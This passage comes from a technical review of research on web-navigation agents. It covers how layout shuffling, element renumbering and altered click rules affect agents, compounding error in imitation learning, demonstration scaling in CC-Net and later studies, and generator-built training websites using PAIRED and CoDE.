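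Matching words also becomes less useful on a large page. Pasupat and colleagues found that a command shared words with an average of 5.9 of the page's leaf elements, even after they excluded very common words. An agent can click the only matching link on a practice page, but it needs context to choose among six matches.

Later experiments varied the number of candidates more directly. In *Prune4Web*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a fine-tuned language model the correct next step, such as finding the destination field, and asked it to choose the element. It was right 46.80% of the time with the full HTML and 90.28% with a list of 20 candidates that always included the right one. In a similar comparison, Kil and colleagues found a much smaller difference, 38.6% with the full HTML and 42.0% with a filtered list.

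The two results differ partly because Kil and colleagues' filter sometimes removed the correct element, while Zhang and colleagues always included it. Long pages can also exceed a model's input limit, so part of the 43-point difference may come from elements the model never received. Both experiments used pretrained language models, and nobody seems to have run the same test on the early encoders. Larger pages probably hurt these encoders too, especially since DOMNet and DOM-Q-Net summarize a page by taking the largest values across all its elements, relevant or not.

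An agent that could practice on the same page could still handle a few hundred elements. On the Alaska Airlines form, which had over 200 elements, DOMNet earned an average reward of 0.97 after training with workflow-guided exploration and one demonstration.

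## Tests that moved, reordered or renumbered page elements

An encoder's design limits what an agent can rely on, but finding out which of those things a trained agent uses requires changing the page and running the agent again. Researchers rarely did this before 2022. The closest they came was when Liu and colleagues tested a single network on a pair of form-filling tasks in MiniWoB++. Later tests were more careful, but they used agents that start from pretrained models.

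### Shuffled fields and varied layouts

In the multi-ordering task, the agent fills in a movie search form with fields for director, genre and year. In one example on the Farama Foundation's *multi-orderings* page, the agent must search for action movies directed by Bowen from 1998. The order of the fields varies from episode to episode. In the multi-layout task, the form's design varies instead. Both tasks take at most four steps.

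Liu and colleagues trained DOMNet on each task in two ways, using 10 demonstrations. One version first imitated the demonstrations and then trained with RL. The other used workflow-guided exploration, where the demonstrations only limit which actions the agent tries. The researchers also scored the exploration policy, called the "workflow policy", by itself. It chooses each step based on a demonstration and the step number, without any input from the page.

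| Task | What varies | Cloning, then RL | Workflow policy alone | Workflow-guided exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multi-ordering | Order of the fields | 5% | 78% | 100% |
| multi-layout | Design of the form | 99% | 9% | 100% |
| click-checkboxes | Which boxes to tick (0 to 6) | 98% | 81% | 100% |
| click-checkboxes-transfer | Number of boxes to tick (0 to 3 in training) | 64% | 17% | 64% |

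DOMNet succeeded in 99% of test episodes on the multi-layout task after training with 10 demonstrations, behavioral cloning and ordinary RL. A fixed routine would not have been enough, since the workflow policy succeeded only 9% of the time, so DOMNet must have used the contents of the page to decide what to do. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these agents simply couldn't handle varied layouts.

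The workflow policy chooses each step without using the page's contents, but a step can describe the element to act on, which probably explains why the policy did so much better on multi-ordering. On the Alaska Airlines form, for example, one step it learned was to type the departure city into a text box near the word "From". The program then finds the elements that fit the description and picks one at random. On the movie form, a step like this would find the director box wherever it was. On multi-layout, a description that fits one design may fit nothing in the next, or may fit several elements. The policy can't detect this and switch to a better description. Liu and colleagues give its inability to respond to different layouts as one reason it works poorly at test time.

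The cloned agent scored 5% on multi-ordering, where three boxes change position, but the same network reached 100% after workflow-guided exploration. Its encoder therefore captured enough information to find each box, so the changes in position alone don't explain the cloned agent's failure.

Unfamiliar field orders can't explain the 5% either. Three fields have only six possible orders, and 10 random demonstrations would include about five of them on average. The cloned agent must have failed mostly on orders it had seen in the demonstrations, so the 5% reflects a failure to learn the training task rather than a failure to transfer.

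Liu and colleagues don't explain this particular score, but they noticed that cloned agents often ended the episode too early, for example by pressing Submit before ticking all the boxes. They suggest this happens because Submit appears in every demonstration, while the other actions vary. Shuffled fields may have made the problem worse. If the demonstrators worked down the form, their first action would have varied with the field order, and only their last, pressing Submit, would always have been the same.

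### Had the agents already seen the test layouts?

During training on multi-ordering, an agent almost certainly sees all six orders of the form. When the order is shuffled at random, this takes about 15 episodes on average, and RL training lasts for far more episodes.

The documentation also doesn't indicate that anyone held out particular arrangements. Pages for tasks with separate training and test versions, such as click-test-transfer, explain how to switch between them, but the multi-orderings page mentions no such switch. In Liu and colleagues' table of these tasks, only the entry for click-checkboxes-transfer mentions different training data. The multi-layout test forms therefore probably came from the same set of designs as the training forms, although neither that table nor the Farama Foundation's list of tasks gives the number of designs.

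Six orders are few enough for an agent to learn a separate routine for each, a behavior that Garcin and colleagues described in video games. Such an agent would score as well on this test as one that reads the labels, so the scores of 99% and 100% are not evidence that an agent reads them.

An experimenter could have used the existing task to test whether an agent reads the labels or has memorized a routine for each order, by training it on five of the six orders and testing it only on the sixth. An agent with five memorized routines would probably put some values in the wrong boxes, while an agent that reads the labels would not. Nobody seems to have published such a test on any web agent before 2022.

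The direct evidence on layouts from this period therefore comes from one research group, which tested one network on two tasks, each with four steps on a very small page. Liu and colleagues report one success rate per task and method, with no range across repeated training runs. Their results suggest that an agent could learn to handle several arrangements if it practiced on all of them. The practice websites in *Adversarial Environment Generation* (2021) vary both in arrangement and in which parts a page contains, so they can't isolate the effect of layout.

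### New numbers of checkboxes, and new buttons

A few MiniWoB++ tasks deliberately differ between training and testing, but not in layout. In click-checkboxes-transfer, the training instructions name at most three boxes to tick, and the test instructions name a different number. The ordinary version has up to six.

Limiting the training instructions in this way lowered the score of cloning followed by RL from 98% on the ordinary task to 64% on the transfer task, and that of workflow-guided exploration from 100% to 64%. A likely mistake is pressing Submit after ticking three boxes, because the agent never earned a reward in training for ticking a fourth.

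The workflow policy fell furthest, from 81% to 17%. It copies the number of steps from a demonstration, so a workflow with three checkbox clicks can't tick five boxes.

These results are the best evidence in this group of tasks that DOMNet could learn a task well and still fail when the test went beyond its training. The page had the same kinds of elements as before, and the agent only had to repeat an action it already knew. However, the results come from one task, and the loss of about 35 points can't be used to predict how a new layout would have affected performance.

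Click-test-transfer is a simpler button-clicking task that uses different buttons in training and testing, according to its Farama Foundation page, which gives the example "Click button ONE." It could have shown whether an agent trained to click some buttons could also click unfamiliar ones. But the Farama Foundation lists it with the easy tasks for debugging, Liu and colleagues left it out of their results table, and no other group from the period seems to have published a score on it.

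### Shuffled reference numbers

In *Navigating WebAI*, Thil, Popa and Spanakis changed the numbers, invisible to users, that identify the elements on a page. They tested WebN-T5, a 2022 model from *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models* built on the pretrained language model T5. It belongs to the generation after DOMNet, QWeb and DOM-Q-Net.

WebN-T5 receives the page's HTML as text, with a reference number for every element. It outputs an action, either click or type, and the number of the element to act on. If the numbers follow the order of the elements and the template never changes that order, a given box will tend to have the same number in every episode. If the username box on the login form is always number 5, for example, the model can learn to output "5" at the start of every login task without using the label.

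The human recordings favor this kind of shortcut. Thil and colleagues plotted how often each reference number was the target of a recorded action and found that the targets were concentrated on a few numbers. They think these numbers belong to the most prominent elements on the pages.

The base-size model was fine-tuned on recordings of 40 MiniWoB tasks, once with the page elements numbered in order and once with the numbers shuffled in every episode.

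| Numbers in training | Numbers in testing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| In order | In order | 35.25% |
| In order | Shuffled | 24.19% |
| Shuffled | Shuffled (apparently) | 37.94% |

Shuffling the numbers at test time lowered the model's success rate by 11 points, or almost a third. The page's labels, text and appearance still provided the same information, so a model that found the right element by its label and then copied the number beside it should have lost little.

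The result shows that the model depended on an arbitrary feature of its training pages. Thil and colleagues conclude that it had been memorizing its tasks rather than understanding them. That is too strong as a description of everything it did, since it kept more than two-thirds of its successes when the numbers no longer helped. Part of the drop may also have come from copying mistakes, because a model that has only seen numbers in order might miscopy them more often when they are out of order, even if it reads the labels.

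Training on shuffled numbers removed the problem. The model scored 37.94%, slightly above the original score, so it could evidently learn these tasks from the other information on the page. It had been using the numbers because they happened to be predictable. The network and the source of the recordings were the same in both conditions, so this is one of the few experiments in which more varied training pages alone made an agent more robust.

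This variety was also unusually easy to add, because a short script can renumber every recorded page without changing which element is correct. The variety found among real airline forms is much harder to produce, since somebody has to write or collect the forms.

The result doesn't apply directly to the agents from before 2022, because DOMNet, QWeb and DOM-Q-Net never had to write a number and so could not have used this exact shortcut. QWeb read the elements as an ordered list and could have learned something similar, but nobody seems to have shuffled that list to measure the effect. Pretraining evidently did not stop WebN-T5 from learning the shortcut, so there is little reason to think a network without pretraining would have avoided an equally convenient one.

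### Shifted layouts and changed click rules

Recent experiments come much closer to a proper layout test. For *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used software to generate 10 working websites, including a shop, an email service and a ride-hailing service, and checked them by hand. They ran 149 tasks on the normal version of each site and on six altered versions. The instructions stayed the same, so any difference in scores comes from the page or from chance.

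The evaluation covered eight models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The score is the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field. An agent can earn credit for a task it doesn't finish, so the scores below aren't comparable with MiniWoB success rates.

| Version of the site | What changes | Checkpoints passed, average of eight models |
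|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing | 53.9% |
| HTML noise | Broken-up text, hidden and decoy elements, altered attributes | 49.8% |
| Unreliable actions | Clicks and text entries fail at random | 46.1% |
| Shifted layout | Text size, rotation and position of elements | 45.8% |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43.0% |
| Double click, with notice | Some buttons need a double click, and the page explains this | 31.3% |
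| Double click, no notice | The same rule without the explanation | 26.2% |

The 53.9% is the average of the eight scores in Bai and colleagues' table of results, though their text gives 54.3%.

Shifting the layout lowered every model's score, by 8 points on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 13.4, so a better score on the normal sites didn't guarantee a smaller loss. Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint on the shifted pages and needed no more steps than on the normal ones, so the pages were still usable.

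The layout condition can enlarge, tilt and move an element all at once, so the average doesn't show how much each change contributed. The agents also received the page's HTML along with screenshots, and their instructions encouraged them to select a button by its text and to use screen coordinates only as a fallback. The performance of a purely visual agent, which would have to click on a point in the picture, might have dropped more.

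Changing what a click does hurt the agents far more than moving the elements. When some buttons needed a double click and the page didn't mention it, the average fell by almost 28 points, more than three times the loss from the shifted layout. A single click only selected the button. In 96% of these runs, the agent immediately repeated the same action at least once, compared with 58% on the normal sites, and one agent repeated an action 92 times in a row. The students worked out the new rule and averaged less than one extra step.

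The explanation on the page raised the average only from 26.2% to 31.3%. The agents evidently had less trouble finding the button than giving up their usual assumption about how buttons work, even with evidence against it on the page. This failure could matter on real sites too, where two date pickers may look alike but respond differently to a click.

None of these models had trained on the 10 generated sites, so the 53.9% is already a score on unfamiliar websites. The 8-point drop is the further loss when those sites were altered. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the generalization gap between familiar and unfamiliar sites.

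### Position and the choice between similar items

Position can also influence an agent when several elements would satisfy the task. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026), Yu, Yu and colleagues used saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR. On each page they changed only the appearance or position of the first item in the list, such as a laptop or a hotel. They made 48 variants in all and gave four agents 50 attempts at each. The agents looked at screenshots, scrolled up and down, and clicked the item they chose.

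OpenAI's computer-use agent clicked on the item in 36.4% of attempts, but in only 5.5% when the item was moved to a sidebar. For UI-TARS, an open model designed for operating screens, the share fell from 25.6% to 6.0%. GLM-4.1v, a general vision-language model, chose the item 28% of the time when it was first in the list and 3% when it was last. A bright background increased how often the item was chosen by about 12 percentage points on average.

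Yu and colleagues also checked whether the agents mentioned the moved item in their written reasoning. OpenAI's agent still mentioned the sidebar item in 45% of attempts, so it often noticed the item and chose another. UI-TARS mentioned it in only 15.5% of attempts, down from 55.6% before the move, so much of the effect on that agent may come from failing to notice the item.

This experiment measured preference, and no item was the correct answer, so an agent that chose a different hotel had not failed. If an agent were told to book the cheapest flight, however, a tendency to pick from the top of the list would cause errors whenever that flight was further down. Yu and colleagues didn't test how far a precise instruction overrides the effect of position, which is more relevant to form filling.

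### Changing the appearance without rearranging the page

Some agents fail even when the arrangement stays the same. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple apps, including a calendar, a to-do list and a shop, and tested agents on 15 short tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a list. They compared the default version of the apps with seven others. Three changed the colors or the font, and four changed the text, for example by translating it into German or adding misleading descriptions. None deliberately rearranged the elements.

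| Agent | Default | Dark theme | Hard-to-read font | German text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 81% | 84% | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 69% | 76% | 82% |
| UI-TARS | 41% | 5% | 43% | 42% |
| Kimi-VL | 21% | 12% | 23% | 2% |

GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet were fairly stable on average, although their scores on individual tasks varied more. UI-TARS almost stopped working in the dark theme but was unaffected by the German text, while Kimi-VL did worst with the German text. When Ullrich and colleagues counted only the tasks that Kimi-VL completed in at least one version, its success rate ranged from 63% down to 4% across versions.

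The drop in UI-TARS's success rate under the dark theme also depended on screen size. In a separate comparison at 1920 by 1080 pixels, it succeeded 69% of the time with the default colors and 6% with the dark theme. At 1280 by 720 pixels, the rates were 63% and 61%, so a test at only that size would have missed the drop.

UI-TARS takes only a picture of the page as input, while GPT-4o and Claude also received a text outline of its elements. The outline, which stays the same when the page's colors change, seems to matter a great deal. On a set of 12 tasks, GPT-4o succeeded every time with both the outline and the picture, in every combination of themes and languages that Ullrich and colleagues tried. With the picture alone, its success rate never exceeded 11%, even in the default version.

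## What human demonstrations covered, and what more of them changed

A demonstration records the pages a person saw and what they did there. People rarely get lost in a simple form, so demonstrations contain few pages with the wrong month selected or an airport in the wrong field. An agent that copies people imperfectly will produce such pages regularly. Humphreys and colleagues thought agents needed far more demonstrations, while Liu and colleagues thought a few were enough if the agent used them differently.

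### One wrong month on an 11-step form

If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, independent of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake, it completes an 11-step booking form about 57% of the time (0.95^11). To succeed 95% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

A person who made mistakes at the same rate would do better than 57%, because someone who opens November instead of October notices and goes back. A cloned agent trained on recordings without such corrections may click on November 21 and continue. The next page is then also unlike the recordings, which makes another mistake more likely.

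Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard result on this compounding of errors. Let ε be the agent's error rate on the pages that the demonstrator visits, and T the number of steps in an episode. When the agent acts on its own, its expected number of mistakes can be as high as

T² × ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains where the square comes from. The agent makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t − 1). If it then gets every later step wrong too, it makes T − t + 1 mistakes in total. For the form above, the average is 2.8 wrong steps per episode. An agent that got back on track after every mistake would average 11 × 0.05 = 0.55. Doubling the form to 22 steps would raise these averages to 9.1 and 1.1.

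This is a worst case, and mistakes do less damage on many web pages. If an agent can undo a wrong click in a step or two, the number of mistakes it makes grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. But on most MiniWoB pages a single uncorrected mistake fails the episode, so an agent's success depends heavily on whether it has learned to correct its mistakes.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The agent acts on its own, an expert labels every state it reaches with the right action, and the agent trains again on the old and new examples together. On the booking form, the expert would see the calendar showing November and mark the back arrow as the right action. Neither DOMNet nor CC-Net used DAgger, which needs an expert available during training. Both used RL, which also makes an agent practice on the pages its own mistakes lead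 to.

It is less clear how much of these methods' benefit comes from stopping errors from compounding. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case a learner can't improve on cloning, even if an expert answers its questions during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) suggests that some of the gains may have causes unrelated to task length.

Pretraining has not removed the drift, though. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that language-model agents move further from the demonstrated states as an episode goes on. According to *LLM4Cov* (2026), Caccia and colleagues concluded in 2024 that training only on an expert's episodes was a central cause of web agents' failure, and that the agents needed training on states they had reached themselves.

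### Submitting too early and going in circles

When Liu and colleagues trained DOMNet by cloning and then RL, the agent commonly failed in two ways. It pressed Submit too early, which probably also hurt it on the shuffled movie form, or it got stuck in a loop of ticking and unticking a checkbox.

The agent probably loops because people seldom untick a box they have just ticked, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do after unticking one. If the agent unticks a box by mistake, it returns to the earlier page, where its most likely action is the one that started the loop. Liu and colleagues attribute both failures to overfitting to parts of the demonstrations.

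Longer tasks give an agent more chances to submit early. After RL, the cloned agent succeeded 98% of the time with up to six boxes to tick, but 0% of the time with 5 to 12. RL could do little to improve an agent that failed this often, because nearly every practice episode ended with the same reward of −1.

### Workflow-guided exploration, step by step

Liu and colleagues' alternative uses demonstrations to narrow down what the agent tries. Take a recording in which somebody forwards Bob's email to Alice.

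1. For each recorded action, a program lists the short descriptions that fit it. The click on Bob's email fits "click an element near the text 'Bob'", which is too specific for other emails. It also fits "click any div", which is too general because a div is a container found all over a page. The most useful descriptions often refer to a field of the instruction, such as "click the text that matches the departure day". A workflow consists of one description for each step.

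2. In a practice episode, the workflow policy picks a demonstration whose instruction has the same fields as the current one. At each step t of demonstration d, it draws a description z with a probability proportional to exp(ψ), where ψ is a single learned number for that combination of z, t and d. It then chooses at random among the actions on the page that fit the description.

3. RL adjusts these numbers, so that descriptions from rewarded episodes become more likely and those that are too narrow or too broad become rare.

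4. The program saves every rewarded episode, and DOMNet trains on the saved episodes. DOMNet also attempts the task on its own, learns from the rewards and adds its successes to the collection. Only DOMNet takes the final test.

The descriptions make the search much shorter. A random agent had less than a 10^-20 chance of earning any reward on the Alaska Airlines form. If a workflow leaves two possible actions at each of 11 steps, one attempt in 2,048 will succeed, and a computer can easily make that many attempts.

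DOMNet therefore learns from successful episodes on many newly generated pages instead of from 10 recorded episodes. Because it also takes actions itself, it can learn from pages that its mistakes produce. With 10 demonstrations, this method raised the success rate from 0% to 84% on the task with 5 to 12 checkboxes, and from 43% to 99% on an email task.

The method still depends on the workflow policy sometimes succeeding. On social-media-all, which takes up to 12 steps, the workflow policy scored 0%, and so did the DOMNet trained with its help. Liu and colleagues also wrote the small description language by hand, and it can't express some actions, such as clicking a synonym of a word in the instruction.

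### Ten demonstrations against a thousand

Liu and colleagues tested whether cloning needed more examples by training DOMNet by cloning and RL with 10, 100, 300 and 1,000 demonstrations on several of their hardest tasks. More demonstrations helped, which supports the view that overfitting was part of the problem. But on all of these tasks, workflow-guided exploration with 10 demonstrations achieved a much higher reward than cloning and RL with 1,000.

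Liu and colleagues describe this as a more than 100-fold gain in efficiency. That figure includes only the human recordings, and the agent still needed many practice episodes with a reward. The comparison also covers tasks chosen for difficulty, and each agent was tested on the task it had practiced. It shows that a hundred times more recordings were a poor substitute for better exploration, but it doesn't show what a further hundredfold increase would do.

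### CC-Net's 2.4 million demonstrations

Humphreys and colleagues went much further. They paid 77 people to perform the 104 tasks and collected 2.4 million demonstrations, averaging about nine seconds each. That is roughly 23,000 per task, compared with 1,000 in Liu and colleagues' largest test. They discarded the roughly 5% of episodes in which the person failed, then trained CC-Net with cloning and RL simultaneously, with equal weight on each.

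They then repeated the training with smaller parts of the dataset. With a thousandth of it, about six hours of recordings, CC-Net quickly overfitted and did no better than with RL alone. Its performance kept improving as they added more data, up to the full dataset. This may help explain why cloning added so little in 2017, when Shi and colleagues had only 17 hours of recordings.

A larger dataset probably also contains more episodes in which someone made a mistake, corrected it and finished the task. The filter removed failed episodes but kept these. They may be rare, but 2.2 million training demonstrations would include many more of them than 2,200 demonstrations would. Nobody seems to have counted them, so their contribution is unknown.

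Even the full dataset was not enough without RL. Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Web Navigation with Instruction-Finetuned Foundation Models*, compare scores on 56 of the tasks. CC-Net averaged 32.0% with cloning alone and 93.5% with cloning and RL, which was also the human average. Humphreys and colleagues' own scores for single tasks show how uneven cloning was:

| Task | Cloning only | Cloning and RL | People |
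|---|---|---|---|
| Click a named button | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Pick a date | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Handle an email | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Log in | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Book a flight | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The login score is the most surprising. The form hardly changes between episodes, and the agent had tens of thousands of recordings per task on average, yet it never logged in when trained by cloning alone. Compounding error is a likely explanation, because CC-Net acts in small steps, such as moving the cursor or clicking, and even a login takes a fairly long series of them. The number of recordings can't have been the only limit, since a pretrained T5 model later scored 48.4% on the same 56 tasks by cloning 12,000 demonstrations, though it had the advantage of choosing page elements directly.

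RL alone also did much worse than the combination. Flight booking has so many possible inputs that an agent starting from random actions would almost never earn a reward. The recordings evidently brought CC-Net close enough to success for RL to start working, and RL then made it reliable.

CC-Net matched people on average, but it did much worse on some tasks and much better on others. It scored 0 on a memory game in which people scored 0.62, because it looked at the screen only about twice a second and missed some of the flashing buttons. On a task with moving objects, it scored 0.88 and people scored 0.18, probably because of network delays. CC-Net's average also depended on a list of ready-made strings that it could type. *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (2023) reports that a prompted language model outperformed CC-Net by 6% when CC-Net did not have that list.

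### Was the size of the dataset the main missing factor?

Humphreys and colleagues concluded that the main thing missing from earlier work was "simply the size of the human trajectory dataset". They have good evidence for this with their own training method. When they varied the amount of data, performance changed with it over a thousandfold range, although they could do only one training run per condition.

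The experiment doesn't show that every method needs this much data, since DOM-Q-Net had already solved the login task with no demonstrations and DOMNet had done so with a handful. Those agents had other help, though. Both chose page elements directly, and DOMNet also had the hand-written workflow language. CC-Net used a mouse and keyboard and had no task-specific guidance, so the recordings replaced some of that engineering. Humphreys and colleagues acknowledge that a different algorithm might have done better with the smaller datasets, but they consider it simpler to collect more data than to search for one, and they note that collection is a one-time cost.

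Humphreys and colleagues claim high scores on MiniWoB++, but the claim can't be extended to new layouts or websites because they trained CC-Net on all 104 tasks and held out no page templates or websites. CC-Net scored 1.00 on both of the form tasks with varying arrangements, up from 0.00 with behavioral cloning alone, but it had trained on those tasks too.

The researchers could have checked whether the claim holds for new pages by training CC-Net on 80 of the tasks, with different amounts of data, and testing it on the other 24. If more recordings of the 80 tasks had steadily raised its score on the other 24, dataset size would have been a good explanation for poor generalization as well.

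### More demonstrations, with some apps held out

Li, Bishop and colleagues at Google DeepMind later ran an experiment of this kind on phone apps, reported in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024). They collected 15,283 demonstrations in 833 Android apps and kept some apps out of training. They fine-tuned a pretrained language model on sets of 5 to 13,604 demonstrations and measured how often it chose the right next action, given only the overall goal.

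| Training demonstrations | Familiar kinds of episode | Held-out apps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9% | 25.7% | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 43.3% | 42.4% | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 | 53.2% | 49.0% | 4.2 points |
| 10,000 | 63.9% | 55.2% | 8.7 points |
| 13,604 | 65.5% | 58.7% | 6.8 points |

More demonstrations helped on the held-out apps too, raising accuracy from 25.7% to 58.7%. But accuracy rose faster on familiar apps, so the gap mostly widened as the dataset grew. When Li and colleagues trained more of the model's parameters on the full dataset, accuracy reached 70.8% on familiar episodes, about 5 points higher than in the last row of the table. On held-out apps it was 58.5%, no higher than in that row.

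These scores are for single steps. If steps are independent, 70.8% per step means finishing a five-step task about 18% of the time, and 58.5% means about 7%. Li and colleagues estimated that to finish 95% of five-step tasks, the model would need 2 million demonstrations for familiar apps and 150 million for unfamiliar ones. The second estimate is rough because it extends a trend line to more than 10,000 times the data they had, but the difference between the two is large enough to matter.

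The gap was smaller when the model also received an instruction for each step, such as "set the hours to 6". With these instructions and the full dataset, accuracy was 83.2% on familiar episodes and 78.5% on held-out apps. Finding the right element in a new app was evidently easier than working out what to do there.

Li and colleagues studied phones and a pretrained model, so their numbers don't apply directly to CC-Net. If anything, their test was more likely to show a benefit from extra data, because each larger sample of demonstrations also covered more apps, while Humphreys and colleagues added recordings of the same 104 tasks. There is little reason to expect that CC-Net's extra data helped more on new pages.

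### Dividing computation between demonstrations and RL

In 2025, Vattikonda and colleagues returned to combining imitation with RL, using language models. A teacher model with 70 billion parameters supplied the demonstrations, and they kept only its successful episodes. A student model with 8 billion parameters first imitated these episodes and then practiced with RL. The researchers switched to RL at different points to compare ways of dividing a fixed amount of computation between imitation and RL.

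The student was tested on MiniWoB++ and on WorkArena, a set of 33 office tasks such as ordering a laptop or filtering a list in business software. Both tests included new variants of tasks it had practiced and tasks held out from training.

| Model | MiniWoB++, new variants | MiniWoB++, held-out tasks | WorkArena, new variants | WorkArena, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
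| RL only | 43.5% | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Imitation only | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| Imitation, then RL | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Teacher | 63.2% | 61.9% | 36.0% | 44.0% |

Combining imitation with RL worked best among the students on all four tests, as it had for CC-Net. On the held-out MiniWoB++ tasks, the combination matched the best result of pure imitation with about 55% of the computation. Switching to RL early, but not at the very start, worked best. In the conference version of the paper, Vattikonda and colleagues recommend spending about a third of the computation on the teacher's demonstrations and the rest on RL.

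Gains from imitation carried over to held-out tasks better than gains from RL. On MiniWoB++, imitation added 26 points on new variants of practiced tasks and 20 on held-out tasks. RL then added 12 points on the new variants but fewer than 7 on the held-out tasks. On WorkArena, RL added 7 points on new variants and 2.4 on held-out tasks, a gain small enough to be chance. A second pair of models showed the same pattern with a slightly different form of RL. RL seems to have made the student more reliable mainly on the tasks it practiced.

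The held-out tasks were often similar to the training tasks. The MiniWoB++ test included the ordinary checkbox task, while training included the versions with synonyms and with a different number of boxes. On WorkArena, the student was trained on ordering several laptops and tablets and tested on ordering another laptop and a watch, all in the same company's software. The experiment measures transfer to new tasks much better than the CC-Net study did, but it doesn't test transfer to a new website.

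Some old failures also remained. The trained agents often repeated the same action and sometimes got stuck in loops, and 14 of the 33 WorkArena tasks stayed completely unsolved. Vattikonda and colleagues attribute the unsolved tasks to the teacher's limits, which left the student nothing to copy, and to rewards too rare for RL to compensate.

Developers have since moved away from collecting more human recordings of the same tasks. Microsoft's *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes human demonstrations as expensive and slow to collect, and trains its agents on episodes that other models generate and automated verifiers check. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing demonstrations to cover many applications, layouts and ways of performing similar operations, the kind of variety that CC-Net's 2.4 million recordings lacked.

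## Training on generated websites, and transfer to parts of real ones

CC-Net's 2.4 million recordings all came from the same 104 kinds of page. Gur and colleagues wanted far more varied practice, but in their 2021 paper they argue that building so many websites by hand is impractical, because a designer would spend a great deal of time and still miss cases that occur on real websites. They therefore trained a second network, the generator, to build websites from ready-made parts while the agent was learning.

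### Forty parts and up to ten pages

Gur and colleagues' system, gMiniWoB ("generative MiniWoB"), has 40 primitives. Each is a small branch of a DOM tree that works by itself, such as a date field, a navigation bar or a product carousel. They chose parts of this size because combining single elements at random produces nonsense. For example, a "First Name" label might end up above the username box, leaving it unclear what to type.

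The primitives come from 11 templates with blanks in them. The template for text fields has a text box and an optional label with the same parent. One primitive fills in the label, while another omits it and puts the field's name inside the box, so the agent sees more than one way of marking a field. But any label is always next to its box in the tree, which isn't true of every real page.

Gur and colleagues describe 26 of the primitives as active, or relevant to the task, though their published list marks only 24. When the generator adds an active primitive, such as a departure date field, the instruction gains a matching entry. Passive primitives add nothing to the instruction. Some, like footers and carousels, are distractions, and others, like the Submit button, only take the agent to the next page.

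A website can have up to 10 pages, and the researchers estimate that the 40 primitives allow about 10^14 different tasks. The order in which the generator adds the primitives determines how a page looks. For example, two generated pages had fields for a city, an address and a card's security code, but in different orders. The shuffled movie form in MiniWoB++ had only six orders, so an agent could have learned a routine for each, but the generated websites vary too much for that to work.

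### How the generator chooses what to build

The generator could combine parts at random, or it could try to make the agent fail. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) use mazes to explain why both approaches go wrong. Blocks placed at random rarely form anything like a maze, and a generator rewarded whenever the agent fails learns to wall off the goal.

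PAIRED adds a second agent for comparison. The generator's reward is the second agent's score minus the first agent's score, a difference called regret. An impossible maze gives the generator no reward because both agents fail, so the generator gets the most reward from mazes that the second agent can solve and the first can't yet.

PAIRED worked poorly on websites. Gur and colleagues found that the two agents often had nearly equal scores early in training, which left the generator with almost no reward to learn from. Training could also stall if the second agent stopped improving. In their version, either agent can be the stronger one:

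regret = max(R_A, R_B) − (R_A + R_B) / 2

R_A and R_B are the two agents' total rewards on the same website.

Regret alone is still a poor training signal when the generator builds very long websites. Every gMiniWoB website can be completed, but an untrained agent with a 50% chance of handling each part correctly will complete a site with two parts a quarter of the time and a site with 20 parts about once in a million attempts. When both agents fail, the regret is zero, so the generator gets no signal that a shorter site would have been more useful.

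The 2022 method from Gur and colleagues, called CoDE (Compositional Design of Environments), fixes this with a difficulty budget:

difficulty = (1[R_best > β] − 1[R_best < δ]) × N / N_max

N is the number of primitives on the site, N_max is the maximum, and R_best is the better agent's reward. Each bracket 1[...] equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. The generator therefore earns more for a larger site if the better agent does well (above β), and loses more for a larger site if even that agent does badly (below δ). Its total reward is

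(1 − α) × regret + α × difficulty

where α sets the weight of the difficulty budget. Suppose α is 0.8, both thresholds are −0.2, and a site can have at most 20 primitives:

| Website | Agents' rewards | Regret | Difficulty | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 parts, one agent ahead | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| 8 parts, both succeed | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 16 parts, both fail | −1 and −1 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.64 |
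| 4 parts, both fail | −1 and −1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.16 |

With regret alone, the last two websites would both earn zero. With the difficulty budget, the generator loses less on the shorter one, so it keeps simplifying until an agent succeeds and then starts adding parts again. (The actual program estimates N from how likely the generator was to skip a part, and it also scales the difficulty term by the better agent's reward.)

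The method needed careful tuning. With α at 0.8, raising both thresholds from −0.2 to 0.2 reduced success on the flight-booking test from 87% to 10%. Gur and colleagues attribute the drop to the generator adding complexity only when the agents were already doing very well.

### Unseen websites made of familiar parts

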